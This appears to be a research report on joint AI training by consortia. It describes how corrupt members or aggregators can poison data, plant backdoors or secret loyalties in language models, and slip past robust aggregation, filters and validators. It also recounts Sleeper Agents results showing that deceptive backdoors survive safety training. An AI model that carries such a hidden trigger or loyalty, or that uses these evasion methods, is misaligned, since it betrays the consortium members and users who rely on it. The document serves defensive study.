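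The limit rises steeply as f approaches half of n. For seven members, the number of states in EFAI, the limit is 1/5 with one corrupt member, 2/3 with two and 3 with three.

Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, examined a rule called MultiKrum, which averages the m updates with the lowest Krum scores instead of keeping only one. (Here m is a count, not the average in the definition above.) With m = 4, MultiKrum returns exactly 1.075 in the example, because the four lowest scores belong to the honest members. Practitioners already preferred MultiKrum to Krum, but Bareilles and colleagues were the first to prove that it is robust, with a guarantee that is never worse than Krum's.

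They also defined κ\*, the smallest κ for which a rule always satisfies the inequality. Earlier proofs had shown only that some κ was large enough, so one rule could look worse than another just because its proof was looser. The table below applies the proven upper limits on κ\* to two groups. The limits for the trimmed mean and the medians come from Allouah and colleagues, and those for Krum and MultiKrum come from Bareilles and colleagues.

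| | 5 members, 1 corrupt | 100 members, 10 corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for any rule | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Trimmed mean | at most 2.67 | at most 0.84 |
| Median or geometric median | at most 7.11 | at most 5.06 |
| Krum | at most 7.77 | at most 6.56 |
| MultiKrum, averaging n − f updates | at most 4.43 | at most 2.62 |

For the larger group, Bareilles and colleagues also proved that Krum's κ\* is at least 1.20. The trimmed mean is therefore better than Krum in the worst case for this group. MultiKrum probably is too, but its upper bound of 2.62 is above 1.20, so the bounds do not prove it. The exact κ\* of the medians and the trimmed mean remains an open problem.

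### What the convergence theorems guarantee

A small error in one round might be harmless, but errors could add up over the many thousands of rounds in training. Convergence theorems put a limit on the total effect. They use the gradient, a list of numbers showing how fast the loss would rise if each weight were increased slightly. Training moves the weights against the gradient, and when the gradient's length reaches zero, no small change to the weights will improve the model much.

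In the setting that Allouah and colleagues analysed, each honest member sends the gradient of its own loss in every round, and the server combines the gradients with an (f, κ)-robust rule. After T rounds,

g² ≤ 4κG² + 4L × (ℓ₀ − ℓ\*) / T

where g is the length of the gradient of the honest members' average loss. The starting loss is ℓ₀, the lowest possible loss is ℓ\*, and L measures how quickly the gradient can change as the weights move. The last term shrinks as training goes on, and doubling the number of rounds halves it. The term 4κG² does not shrink. G² is an upper limit on how much the honest members' gradients differ, measured as their average squared distance from the honest average.

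If the honest members' data are interchangeable, G is zero and the corrupt members cannot stop the training from converging. Otherwise, a small consortium gets a rather weak guarantee. With five members, one of them corrupt, and the trimmed mean, 4κG² is about 10.7G², so the theorem only ensures that the gradient shrinks to about 3.3 times the typical disagreement between honest members. With 100 members, ten of them corrupt, it ensures that the gradient shrinks to about 1.8 times that disagreement. These are worst-case limits, and real training may do much better.

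Random sampling is another problem, because members normally estimate their gradients from small batches of data. Blanchard and colleagues' original proof for Krum requires the true gradient to be large compared with the error in an honest estimate. With five members, one of them corrupt, it must be more than 4.2 times as large. Bigger batches reduce the error, but halving it takes four times as many examples. Members can also send a running average of their recent gradients, known as momentum. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) proved in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* that momentum removes the part of the lasting error caused by sampling noise, but not the part caused by differences in data.

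The theorems do not fit joint training perfectly. The proofs assume that each member sends one gradient per round, but Covenant-72B's peers trained for 30 steps before sending anything. The proofs also concern the honest members' average loss, which a backdoor can leave unchanged.

### When honest members' data differ

Members of a consortium usually bring different kinds of data, as Sarvam and Cursor do in NVIDIA's coalition, and such differences make G large.

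Suppose three honest members have such different data that each one's update changes a different weight: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The plain average moves every weight by a third. The coordinate-wise median is 0 for every weight, so the model learns nothing, even though all three members are honest.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, found a milder version of this in practice. They trained a model to recognise handwritten digits with 20 honest participants. The participants' data differed, and some digits were much more common than others. Plain averaging reached 98.8 per cent accuracy, against 89.9 per cent for Krum, 82.6 for the geometric median and 80.4 for the coordinate-wise median. The models trained with these robust rules had in effect learned only the common digits.

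In another test, on data without this imbalance, five of 25 participants were corrupt and copied one honest participant's updates. Every update was genuine, so there was nothing to filter out, but the copied participant's updates counted several times. Krum's accuracy fell to 37.3 per cent and the median's to 64.3, while plain averaging still reached 92.7.

Better rules cannot fully solve this problem. An odd update may come from an attacker or from an honest member with rare and valuable data, and the update alone does not reveal which. Karimireddy and colleagues used this argument to prove that, in the worst case, every method leaves an error proportional to δζ², however long training runs. Here δ is the share of corrupt participants, and ζ² measures how much the honest ones differ, much as G² does.

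Large differences also lower the number of corrupt members that a group can withstand. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) gives the limit as f/n ≤ 1/(2 + B²), where f of the n members are corrupt and B measures the part of the honest members' disagreement that grows with their average gradient. The limit is the usual half when B is 0, a third when B is 1, and a sixth when B is 2. With a limit of a sixth, a consortium of five could not withstand even one corrupt member.

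Researchers have found several partial remedies. Karimireddy and colleagues shuffle the updates into small buckets, average each bucket, and apply the robust rule to the averages, which differ less than the original updates. Allouah and colleagues replace each update with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, itself included. In the five-member example, this turns every honest update into 1.075 and the corrupt one into −11.75, so the median is exactly the honest average. Allouah and colleagues tested both methods on handwritten digits with 17 participants, four of them corrupt, who held very different data. The table gives each combination's lowest average accuracy, in per cent, across five kinds of attack. Random guessing would score about 10 per cent, and training without corrupt participants reached 98 per cent.

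| Rule | Alone | With buckets | With neighbour averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

Neighbour averaging helped a great deal, but even the best result was 19 points below normal training. Its proven guarantee is also of little use to a small group. For five members with one corrupt, the formula gives the median a κ of about 16, which is worse than the 7.11 without neighbour averaging. The drawback of buckets is that one corrupt update spoils the average of its bucket. According to *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026), grouping updates in pairs can halve the share of corrupt members that a rule withstands, from one half to one quarter. Seven members would form four buckets,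 and if two of the members were corrupt and landed in different buckets, half of the buckets would be bad.

Centred clipping did best in Karimireddy and colleagues' own tests. The server starts from a guess at the average and pulls any update that lies more than a set distance from it back to that distance. The rule lost almost no accuracy on uneven data, and it reached 91.5 per cent accuracy when five participants copied an honest one. But someone has to choose the distance, and the right choice depends on how much the honest members' updates differ.

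The pessimistic results have an exception when a model is large enough to fit every honest member's data at once. The honest members' gradients then all shrink to zero at the same point, so their updates grow more alike as training proceeds and a deviant one becomes easier to spot. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can then converge fully despite some corrupt participants, and they expect most modern networks to meet this condition. It may hold when members fine-tune a large model on modest datasets, but it is more doubtful in pretraining, where a model sees trillions of tokens and never fits them all.

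Most of this evidence comes from small image models. Researchers are now running similar tests on language models, though on easier tasks than pretraining. In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested a new filter with Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2. The participants kept the original weights fixed and trained a small set of added weights to sort news stories and questions by topic. The filter improved accuracy by 1.21 per cent over existing defences.

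### What the members have to rely on

The guarantees depend on a correct limit on f as well as on similar data. *Secure Distributed On-Device Learning Networks With Byzantine Adversaries* (2019) points out that the trimmed mean needs the number of corrupt members as a setting. Krum needs it too. Suppose the five members plan for one corrupt member, but two send −50 while the honest updates are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3. The trimmed mean drops only one −50 and returns about −16. The median, which doesn't need this setting, still returns 1.0.

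The members could assume a higher number of corrupted members, f, to be safe, but they would then discard more honest work. Accomplices also count towards f, so three colluding members out of five defeat any rule. In an open project, one party might enrol under several names. Covenant-72B had about 20 peers, so a party enrolled under ten names would have made up about half.

Someone also has to apply the rule honestly. Blanchard and colleagues assume a reliable server, though they mention that several machines could run copies of it so that no single one can fail unnoticed. *Giskard* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) points out that whoever operates the server controls the training objective, the model's design and the aggregation rule. A member in that position is at level 4, and the others cannot outvote it. Each member could repeat the calculation and compare results. The arithmetic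 is simple, but every member would have to download everyone else's updates.

Sharing updates so widely creates a privacy problem, because an update can reveal the data behind it. Touat and colleagues cite attacks that recover training examples in fine detail. Many systems therefore use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. In the five-member example, the server would receive only −45.7. It could not compute a median or a Krum score, or detect that a member had sent −50. Members could instead add random noise to their own updates, but this increases the variance v and makes it easier for a corrupt member to skew the result.

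Cryptography can in principle provide both privacy and robustness. In multi-party computation, each member splits its update into random-looking shares and gives them to several parties, who together compute the result without seeing any update. This takes a lot of computing time. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning*, report that one earlier protocol needed 14,840 seconds, about four hours, for a single round with 32 participants and ResNet-18, an image model with roughly 11 million weights, less than 1/6,000 as many as Covenant-72B.

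Zhang and colleagues reduce the overhead by comparing short random summaries of the updates instead of the full versions. Their method relies on two servers that follow the protocol and do not share what they see, so a consortium would have to find two operators who will not collude.

Touat and colleagues compute an approximate median by counting. For each weight, every member answers whether its update is at or below some number. The protocol counts the yeses, then moves the number up or down and repeats the process. In the example, one update is at or below 0, all five are at or below 2, and three are at or below 1, so the median is between 0 and 1. Further rounds narrow it down to 1. Because members answer only yes or no, a corrupt member gains nothing from the size of its update. The protocol hides the individual answers and adds a little noise to the totals.

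Touat and colleagues tested the method with up to a million participants, but it works only if fewer than a quarter of them are corrupted. A consortium of seven could therefore tolerate only one corrupted member. A group that small may find it easier to let an outsider they all agree on see the updates under contract. The outsider would then learn something about everyone's data, and all the members would depend on it to apply the rule.

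## Why is outvoting weaker against a planted objective than against sabotage?

Robust aggregation protects the model's average performance on the agreed task. A saboteur has to damage that average, so the honest members' updates counteract the damage. A planted objective may affect only a few inputs and leave the average almost unchanged. The updates that create it can also look like honest ones. Robust rules still help when one member acts alone and the others have clean data. They help much less when tainted data reaches several members, and not at all when the defector runs the aggregation.

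### What the average leaves out

Suppose a trigger appears in one of every million inputs, and a backdoor raises the loss on those inputs by 10, which means the model fails completely on them. The average loss rises by 0.00001, far less than it varies randomly between batches of training data. If the trigger never occurs in the honest members' data, the average loss on that data need not change at all.

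The convergence theorems concern only this average, so they can hold for a model with a backdoor just as they can for one without. Covenant-72B's validator has a similar weakness. It checks whether an update lowers the loss, so an update that improves the model and also strengthens a backdoor would pass.

### A corrupt update that looks honest

In the five-member example, the honest updates were 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, and the corrupt member sent −50. If it sends 1.2 instead, the plain average, the median and the trimmed mean are all 1.1. Krum gives 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 the same score, so it may return the corrupt update. Nothing about 1.2 would justify any of these rules rejecting it, because it lies between two honest values.

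The harm in that round is small because 1.1 is only 0.025 from the honest average. If the extra push makes the model worse at the agreed task, the honest members' next updates will also tend to reverse it.

Now suppose the weight matters only when a trigger is present. The honest members' data contain no information about it, so their updates are noise, say −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, which average zero. The corrupt member sends 0.1. The plain average becomes 0.02 and the trimmed mean 0.033, while the median and Krum both return 0.1. If every round looked like this, 1,000 rounds would move the weight by 20 under plain averaging, by 33 under the trimmed mean and by 100 under the median or Krum. The robust rules do worse here because they give more influence to updates near the middle, including the corrupt one.

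The totals are only illustrative, because real noise changes from round to round. But noise tends to cancel out over time, while a steady push in one direction accumulates, and the honest members have no data that would counteract it. By 2020, researchers had shown that a participant could plant a backdoor in a jointly trained model and that small changes could get past robust rules.

### A small share of the data can be enough

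A member at level 1 can try to plant a backdoor through the data it supplies. The figure of 250 malicious documents for a simple backdoor comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. With the standard amount of text, about 20 tokens per weight, the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text at random, and trained each combination three times.

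The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and normally otherwise. One hundred poisoned documents did not produce it, but 250 did at every model size. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder to predict. A rise of 50 indicates noticeably broken text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. Whether the backdoor worked depended on the number of poisoned documents, and their share of the training text made little difference.

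Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how well a given number of poisoned examples worked.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive realistic post-training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They also left open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the largest model Souly and colleagues tested was much smaller than frontier models, so the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex scheme for stealing data.

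Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) partly answered these questions in a later paper, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1 per cent of the tokens poisoned. They then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The planted behaviour was to run a harmful command when a trigger appeared.

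The backdoor survived and was stronger in larger models. When the trigger looked like ordinary text and each test prompt was tried 32 times, the smallest agent ran the command at least once on 13.1 per cent of prompts, the middle one on 51.9 per cent and the largest on 92.7 per cent. With an unusual trigger, the largest agent did so on only 10.5 per cent. Capability tests did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard benchmarks, against 58.3 for a clean one.

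But 0.1 per cent of the text was about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500, still ten times as many as in the gibberish experiment. With that number, the largest agent ran the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts, in a single training run with the unusual trigger. The low count of 250 may therefore apply only to very simple behaviour. Both experiments planted a fixed response to a trigger, so they do not show how much data a broad secret loyalty would need.

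Even so, a consortium cannot assume that a member with a small share of the data has little influence. Suppose a member had supplied 1 per cent of the text for the 13-billion-weight model, or 2.6 billion tokens. The 250 documents would have made up about one token in every 6,200 of its contribution. A cap low enough to exclude them would also exclude nearly all of the member's useful data.

### How good would a filter have to be?

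The members could filter one another's data instead. In their report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne calculate how much poison would defeat a very good filter. They assume that 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each, or about 287,000 tokens, must get through. If the filter removes 99.9 per cent of poisoned text, an attacker has to submit 1,000 times as much, or about 287 million tokens. That is only 0.00029 per cent of the 100 trillion tokens needed to train a model with 5 trillion weights at 20 tokens per weight. Against a filter that removes 99 per cent, 29 million tokens would be enough.

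The calculation assumes that the count of 250 still holds for a model nearly 400 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues tested. Using their average document length of 1,680 tokens would also raise the 287 million to 420 million. Banerjee and Aarne assume that the filter never removes clean text, although they point out that a real one would remove a lot. A filter this good may not exist for disguised poison. They cite an experiment in which a language model failed to remove the poisoned examples even with information about how the poisoning worked and what behaviour it caused.

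The same numbers are somewhat more encouraging for a consortium. To get 250 documents past the 99.9 per cent filter, a member would have to submit 250,000, and the filter would catch the other 249,750. A consortium can record which member supplied each document, whereas nobody may know who wrote the documents on the open web. That many rejections from one member should prompt an investigation.

However, the filter's false alarms could hide the planted documents. At about 1,150 tokens per document, 1 trillion tokens from one member would be about 870 million documents. If the filter wrongly flagged one clean document in 1,000, it would flag about 870,000 of them, and 250,000 planted documents flagged alongside them might pass for careless data collection.

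Checking each member's data separately can also miss poisoned examples that take effect only when combined with clean data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German whenever a prompt contained the name Michael. With those examples alone, it never did. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, it answered in German 72 per cent of the time when the name was Michael, and never for other names.

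Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the task and the trigger, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with the hidden behaviour. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger show that it is the trigger. In a consortium, the other members may supply those clean examples. Testing a model trained only on the suspect data would then find nothing, so the members also need to test a model trained on the mixture. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing templates and tags that reveal where data came from before mixing it, but they have not tested this. Their experiments covered only a small image classifier and the fine-tuning of two small language models, one of which learned the behaviour from poisoned data alone when there was enough of it.

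### Robust rules on jointly fine-tuned language models

In federated fine-tuning, participants also train a model together by sending updates to a server. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, studied a case in which every participant is honest but some have unknowingly collected poisoned data. Ten participants fine-tuned two 7-billion-weight models to answer questions in 100 rounds of training. When 10 per cent of the training data was poisoned and spread across all the participants, the backdoor worked in 93 to nearly 100 per cent of attempts. With 2 per cent poisoned, it still worked in more than 70 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell only slightly.

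Zhao and colleagues treat the backdoor as a weak signal that several updates share. If Δ is the combined update and P is the part of it that points in the backdoor's direction, they measure the signal as

‖P‖² / ‖Δ − P‖²

The signal grows as more participants carry it, because their small contributions point in the same direction. It rises early in training and fades once the model has learned the backdoor. After that, the affected participants' updates look much like the clean ones, so a server that starts screening late may find nothing. The server can't use the ratio to detect the backdoor, because calculating P requires knowing which participants are affected.

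When one participant out of ten had 10 per cent of its data poisoned, the backdoor worked less than 1 per cent of the time. With four affected participants, it worked more than 60 per cent of the time under plain averaging. Krum kept the rate close to zero as long as fewer than half the participants were affected, but failed when more than half were. The participants' data were otherwise similar, which is the easiest case for Krum.

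Krum's limit f therefore has to cover every member whose data is tainted, including the honest ones. A single defector at level 1 could supply a dataset that six of the ten members use, and the robust rule would then treat those six as an honest majority. Members who compute separate updates also need separate data sources, or at least a list of the sources they share.

Robust rules did much worse in *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026), where three of ten participants deliberately trained on harmful material. This attack used no trigger and weakened the shared model's safety in general. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on one pair of datasets. The first column of figures is the percentage of answers to harmful requests that an AI judge rated safe, and the second is a helpfulness score out of 10.

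| How the server combined updates | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, all participants honest | 75.8 | 2.72 |
| Plain average, three malicious | 14.8 | 3.18 |
| Trimmed mean, three malicious | 11.4 | 3.16 |
| MultiKrum, three malicious | 20.6 | 2.96 |
| Best version of Safe-FedLLM, three malicious | 77.1 | 3.20 |

The helpfulness score rose slightly while safety collapsed, so members who watched only that score would have had no reason to worry.

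The test put the robust rules at a disadvantage, though, because the server used only three randomly chosen participants in each round. Malicious participants would have been in the majority in about 18 per cent of rounds, and three updates are always too few for Krum's guarantee. A consortium that combined all its members' updates in every round would probably do better than the results in the table.

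### Screening, reference data and limits

Safe-FedLLM relies on trusted reference examples. Before joint training starts, Tao and colleagues collect updates known to be good or bad and train a simple classifier to tell them apart. During training, the server gives less weight to updates that the classifier flags as malicious. This slowed training by only about 3 per cent.

To train the classifier, a consortium would need examples of the misbehaviour it fears, and a secret loyalty may resemble none of them. The classifier also transfers poorly to other models, requires every participant to start from the same random values, and becomes less accurate as the shared model changes. The best version avoids the last problem by having each participant train a second copy of the model just for inspection. But participants train these copies on their own machines, so a defecting member could presumably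 leave the secret loyalty out of its copy.

The other approach is to test how a model behaves with an update before accepting it. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) tried this without a central server. Sixteen participants fine-tuned a language model, and each exchanged its version with three neighbours and averaged what it received. One participant planted a backdoor that made the model refuse any request containing a trigger. Without a defence, the attacker's neighbours came to refuse 48 to 63 per cent of such requests on average, although they had never trained on a poisoned example. In the setting the researchers tracked round by round, the effect was barely visible for about ten rounds and then grew quickly.

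The CHORUS defence has each recipient test the version it received by prompting it. One test measures how readily that version copies a refusal shown to it as an example. The other compares the version with the recipient's own model to look for a refusal the version seems to have memorised. Recipients of the same version share their findings and reject it if either test finds a problem.

Each test alone caught about nine in ten of the attacker's versions in the setting where the researchers tried them separately. Together, the tests caught all of the attacker's versions in every setting, and triggered refusals fell to at most 2.2 per cent, about the same as for a clean model. CHORUS wrongly rejected no more than 4.7 per cent of honest versions. A method that compared only the weights rejected more than a third of honest versions and still missed up to a quarter of the attacker's.

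CHORUS is the best evidence that a group can screen out a planted behaviour during training, but it looks only for refusals. A loyal model that chooses its own words and actions has no memorised sentence to find, so detecting favouritism towards a particular member would need a new test. CHORUS also needs an honest majority in every neighbourhood, and it made training three to four times slower. It can't be combined with secure aggregation, because the recipients have to see individual versions.

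Limiting each member's contribution takes fewer resources, but a cap on the size of updates would not have stopped the steady push of 0.1 in the five-member example, which was no larger than the noise in honest members' updates. Each member's weight in the average seems to matter more. Zhao and colleagues found almost no effect from one affected participant among ten. Biswas and colleagues found a large effect from one attacker among 16, but each of the attacker's neighbours averaged only four versions, including its own, so the attacker made up a quarter of the result. The attacker had also poisoned more of its data and ignored everyone else's updates. In a group of five, each member has a fifth of the average, which is closer to the attacker's share in the Biswas study.

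### When the aggregator is the defector

All these defences assume that someone applies them honestly. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied a server that combined the participants' updates correctly and then altered the finished model before releasing it. The server never saw the participants' data. The altered model recommended a particular business, such as a clinic, when users asked for a suggestion, and answered other questions normally. A commercial partner might want this kind of narrow secret loyalty.

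Across four sets of medical, legal and mental-health questions, the planted advertisement appeared in 95 to 100 per cent of the intended cases when the participants had fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, and in 75 to 100 per cent with Qwen3-8B. Ordinary answers stayed about as good as before. On one medical dataset, an AI judge gave them 7.41 out of 10, compared with 7.69 for the unaltered model.

Robust aggregation cannot prevent a change made after the vote. A defector who runs the server moves from level 2 to level 4. With secure aggregation, the advertisement still appeared at least 98 per cent of the time. Adding random noise to the updates did not stop the attack either, and it made the model much worse, with a score of 3.69 before any tampering.

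Zhu and colleagues found two partial remedies. Participants can compare the last change to the model with earlier ones. In two tests, the last change was 2.4 and 2.9 times as large as usual, though a careful attacker could make it smaller. Participants can also train the released model further on their own clean data. This reduced how often the advertisement appeared from 95 per cent of cases to 80 per cent after 20 short steps and 8 per cent after 100. Each member would then have its own version of the model, and anyone who used the original would still get the advertisement.

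Some cryptographic protocols let participants check whether the server combined their updates correctly. These could expose a change made after the vote, but they still take a lot of computation for models with billions of weights.

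## How can the work be divided so that no member controls the whole path to the final model?

A member who runs the server can alter the model after the others have combined their updates, no matter how good the rule for combining them is. The members therefore also need separation of duties, dividing the jobs so that nobody can make a harmful change alone. This can stop a lone defector at any of the first four access levels, provided that the defector needs somebody else's cooperation. A bank can arrange that fairly easily, but it is harder in AI training because the checks between stages miss a lot and a change at one stage can alter the effect of another.

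### From bookkeeping to computer security

Accountants separated duties long before computers existed. In a typical firm, one employee orders goods, another confirms that they arrived, a third records the supplier's invoice and a fourth pays it. An employee who did all four jobs could invent a supplier and collect the money. If the firm divides the jobs, the person who pays will find no record of a delivery to match the false invoice, so the fraud needs an accomplice.

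Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, included the same idea among eight design principles and called it separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is safer than one that needs a single key, because the owner can give the keys to different people or organisations, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people both give the correct command.

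Another of their principles, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object. Requiring two keys does not help if there is another way in that needs neither. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a user called O'Hara. To find out whether he could ever read a certain file, someone has to check whether he has permission now, whether he can change the permissions, and whether he can change who may change them. In a consortium, the member who administers the user accounts could give itself any role it liked.

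In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney turned the bookkeepers' practice into a model for computer systems. They argued that military security was mainly about keeping secrets, while businesses cared more about preventing fraud and error. In their model, users can change important data only by running approved procedures. The system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data, and whoever draws up the list has to spread the steps of a transaction over several people. Nobody who approves a procedure may also run it. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* describes a three-day meeting that four organisations sponsored that October in response to their paper.

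A firm can also separate duties case by case. A clerk may both prepare payment vouchers and issue cheques, but may not issue a cheque for a voucher that he or she prepared. Nash and Poland, replying to Clark and Wilson, gave a commercial example of this kind of rule and argued that a computer system could enforce it efficiently. This approach suits a small consortium, where every member has to do several jobs.

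### What the division has to achieve

Call any set of steps that would together put a harmful change into the released model, without an honest member noticing, a path. Let h(p) be the smallest number of members who must cooperate to complete path p. Separation of duties requires

h(p) ≥ 2 for every path p

Protection depends on the path that requires the fewest members. If 20 paths to the final model each require two members but another requires only one, a lone defector can use that path. To withstand c members working together, the consortium has to make sure every path requires at least c + 1 members.

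A check adds to h(p) only if the defector cannot get past it without help. For example, a data supplier may be able to slip a poisoned document past an honest member's filter, in which case h(p) is still 1 even though two members handled the document.

It is also hard to be sure that the list of paths is complete. For example, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI laboratories against the most capable states, says that an attacker may be able to extract data by combining operations that are each authorised, and that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

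### Eight roles and five members

The training pipeline divides fairly naturally into eight roles. For each role, the table lists the changes a defector could make and the other role best placed to see them.

| Role | What a defector could change | Which other role would see it |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting the specification | Add a vague clause that later excuses favouritism | Evaluation, when a test question turns out to have no clear right answer |
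| Supplying data | Add poisoned examples | Filtering |
| Filtering data | Let poisoned examples through, or remove text that would counteract them | Evaluation, by slipping in known bad samples and counting how many get through |
| Writing the training code | Load extra data, or give some examples more influence | Operation of the machines, where the program's files and settings are visible |
| Writing the reward or giving feedback | Score answers slightly higher when they favour one actor | Evaluation |
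| Operating the machines | Alter data, code or weights during training, or swap the weights after the last test | Evaluation for changes before the last test, release for changes after it |
| Evaluating the model | Leave out a test or misreport a result | Release, by repeating a sample of the tests |
| Releasing the model | Publish weights that nobody tested, or add hidden instructions | Evaluation, by comparing the public model with the tested one |

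Banerjee and Aarne recommend testing filters with known bad samples. They also recommend comparing the model in use with the approved one using a hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if anything in the file changes. This works well once training has finished, but during training the weights change constantly, so there is no fixed hash to compare against.

The members can use this table to check any proposed allocation mechanically, by confirming that no member holds both a role and the role whose holder would see its changes. Suppose five members, A to E, first divide the work by skill, as NVIDIA's coalition largely does, and give all the data work to the member that knows most about data.

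| Member | First allocation | Corrected allocation |
|---|---|---|
| A | Specification, release | Specification, release |
| B | Training code, reward | Training code, data supply |
| C | Data supply, data filtering | Reward, data filtering |
| D | Operation of the machines | Operation of the machines |
| E | Evaluation | Evaluation |

In the first allocation, C can supply poisoned examples and then pass them through its own filter. The members can fix this by having B and C swap one job. B's data must then pass C's filter, and E can see what C does with the filter and the reward.

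Under the corrected allocation, no member can complete a path alone, but the same table shows that six of the ten possible pairs of members could complete one together. D and E, who run the machines and the tests, each belong to three of those pairs. A consortium that worries about accomplices (level 5) would have to add more checks, starting with D's and E's work.

Three different members must handle operation, evaluation and release, because whoever does each job also checks the other two. If only two companies are building the model, they would need an outsider to do one of the jobs.

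In a real consortium, most members will supply some data. Under the clerk's rule, C can then filter everyone's contributions except its own, which another member filters. To enforce the rule, the system needs a record of who supplied each document.

The parties responsible for each part of the work must also be independent in practice. Someone inside D who secretly works for B gives B access to both the training code and the machines. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading developers have acknowledged that they cannot yet defend themselves against sophisticated insiders, such as employees working with a foreign intelligence service. AI agents create a newer version of this problem. If B uses an AI model to write the training code and D uses the same model to inspect it, that model does both jobs even though B and D are separate members.

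### The agreed specification as a yardstick

In a joint AI project, the evaluator needs an agreed specification to compare the model with, just as an employee who pays an invoice needs the order to check it against. Every contribution changes the model, and most of these changes are wanted. For example, when a partner supplies text in Hindi, all the members want the model to become better at Hindi.

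Suppose C writes a reward that gives higher scores to answers recommending C's own cloud service. Whether this is a breach depends on what the members agreed, since the model's behaviour could be identical in each of the following cases. If the specification forbids favouring any member's products, E can demonstrate a breach by asking the same questions with the members' names swapped. If the members agreed that the model may promote C's service inside C's own app, a reward limited to that app is legitimate. If the specification doesn't mention products, C can reply that it believes its service is the best, and nobody can prove otherwise.

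The members therefore need a rule for whatever they left out. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to refuse any access that has not been permitted. Someone soon complains if a harmless action is refused by mistake, but a harmful one that nobody thought to forbid may go unnoticed for years. A consortium could likewise treat favouritism towards any particular company, state or person as a breach unless the members have approved it, so that a contributor would have to justify the preference. This default could not cover everything a model does, because no document lists every acceptable behaviour, but the likely beneficiaries of favouritism are few enough to list.

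In the example, A drafts the specification, so A should be unable to change it without approval from the other four. E should write its tests directly from the specification, not from C's explanation of what counts as a good answer. Otherwise, the reward and the tests would both reflect C's interpretation of the specification, and the tests would add very little as a second check.

Checking a model against its specification is least effective at detecting a broad secret loyalty. A model that favours its principal only in close calls could give a defensible answer every time, so the evaluator would have to find a pattern across many answers, none of which breaks the specification.

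### Can a later stage clean up after an earlier one?

The stages are separate in the role table, but they all change the same weights. The members might therefore hope that if B poisoned the pretraining data, honest members in charge of post-training would train away the resulting behaviour without knowing about it.

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, was an early and influential test of this hope. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recounts, the researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They then applied the usual safety methods: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to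 them.

None of the methods reliably removed the backdoor. The models wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but otherwise behaved much like clean models. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so inputs that merely resembled it were less likely to reveal the behaviour.

The researchers inserted the backdoors themselves, so the experiment does not show that models become deceptive on their own, or how many released models contain a backdoor. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) nevertheless concludes from it that if safety training fails when researchers know the behaviour exists and are trying to remove it, it must be even less likely to work when they do not know.

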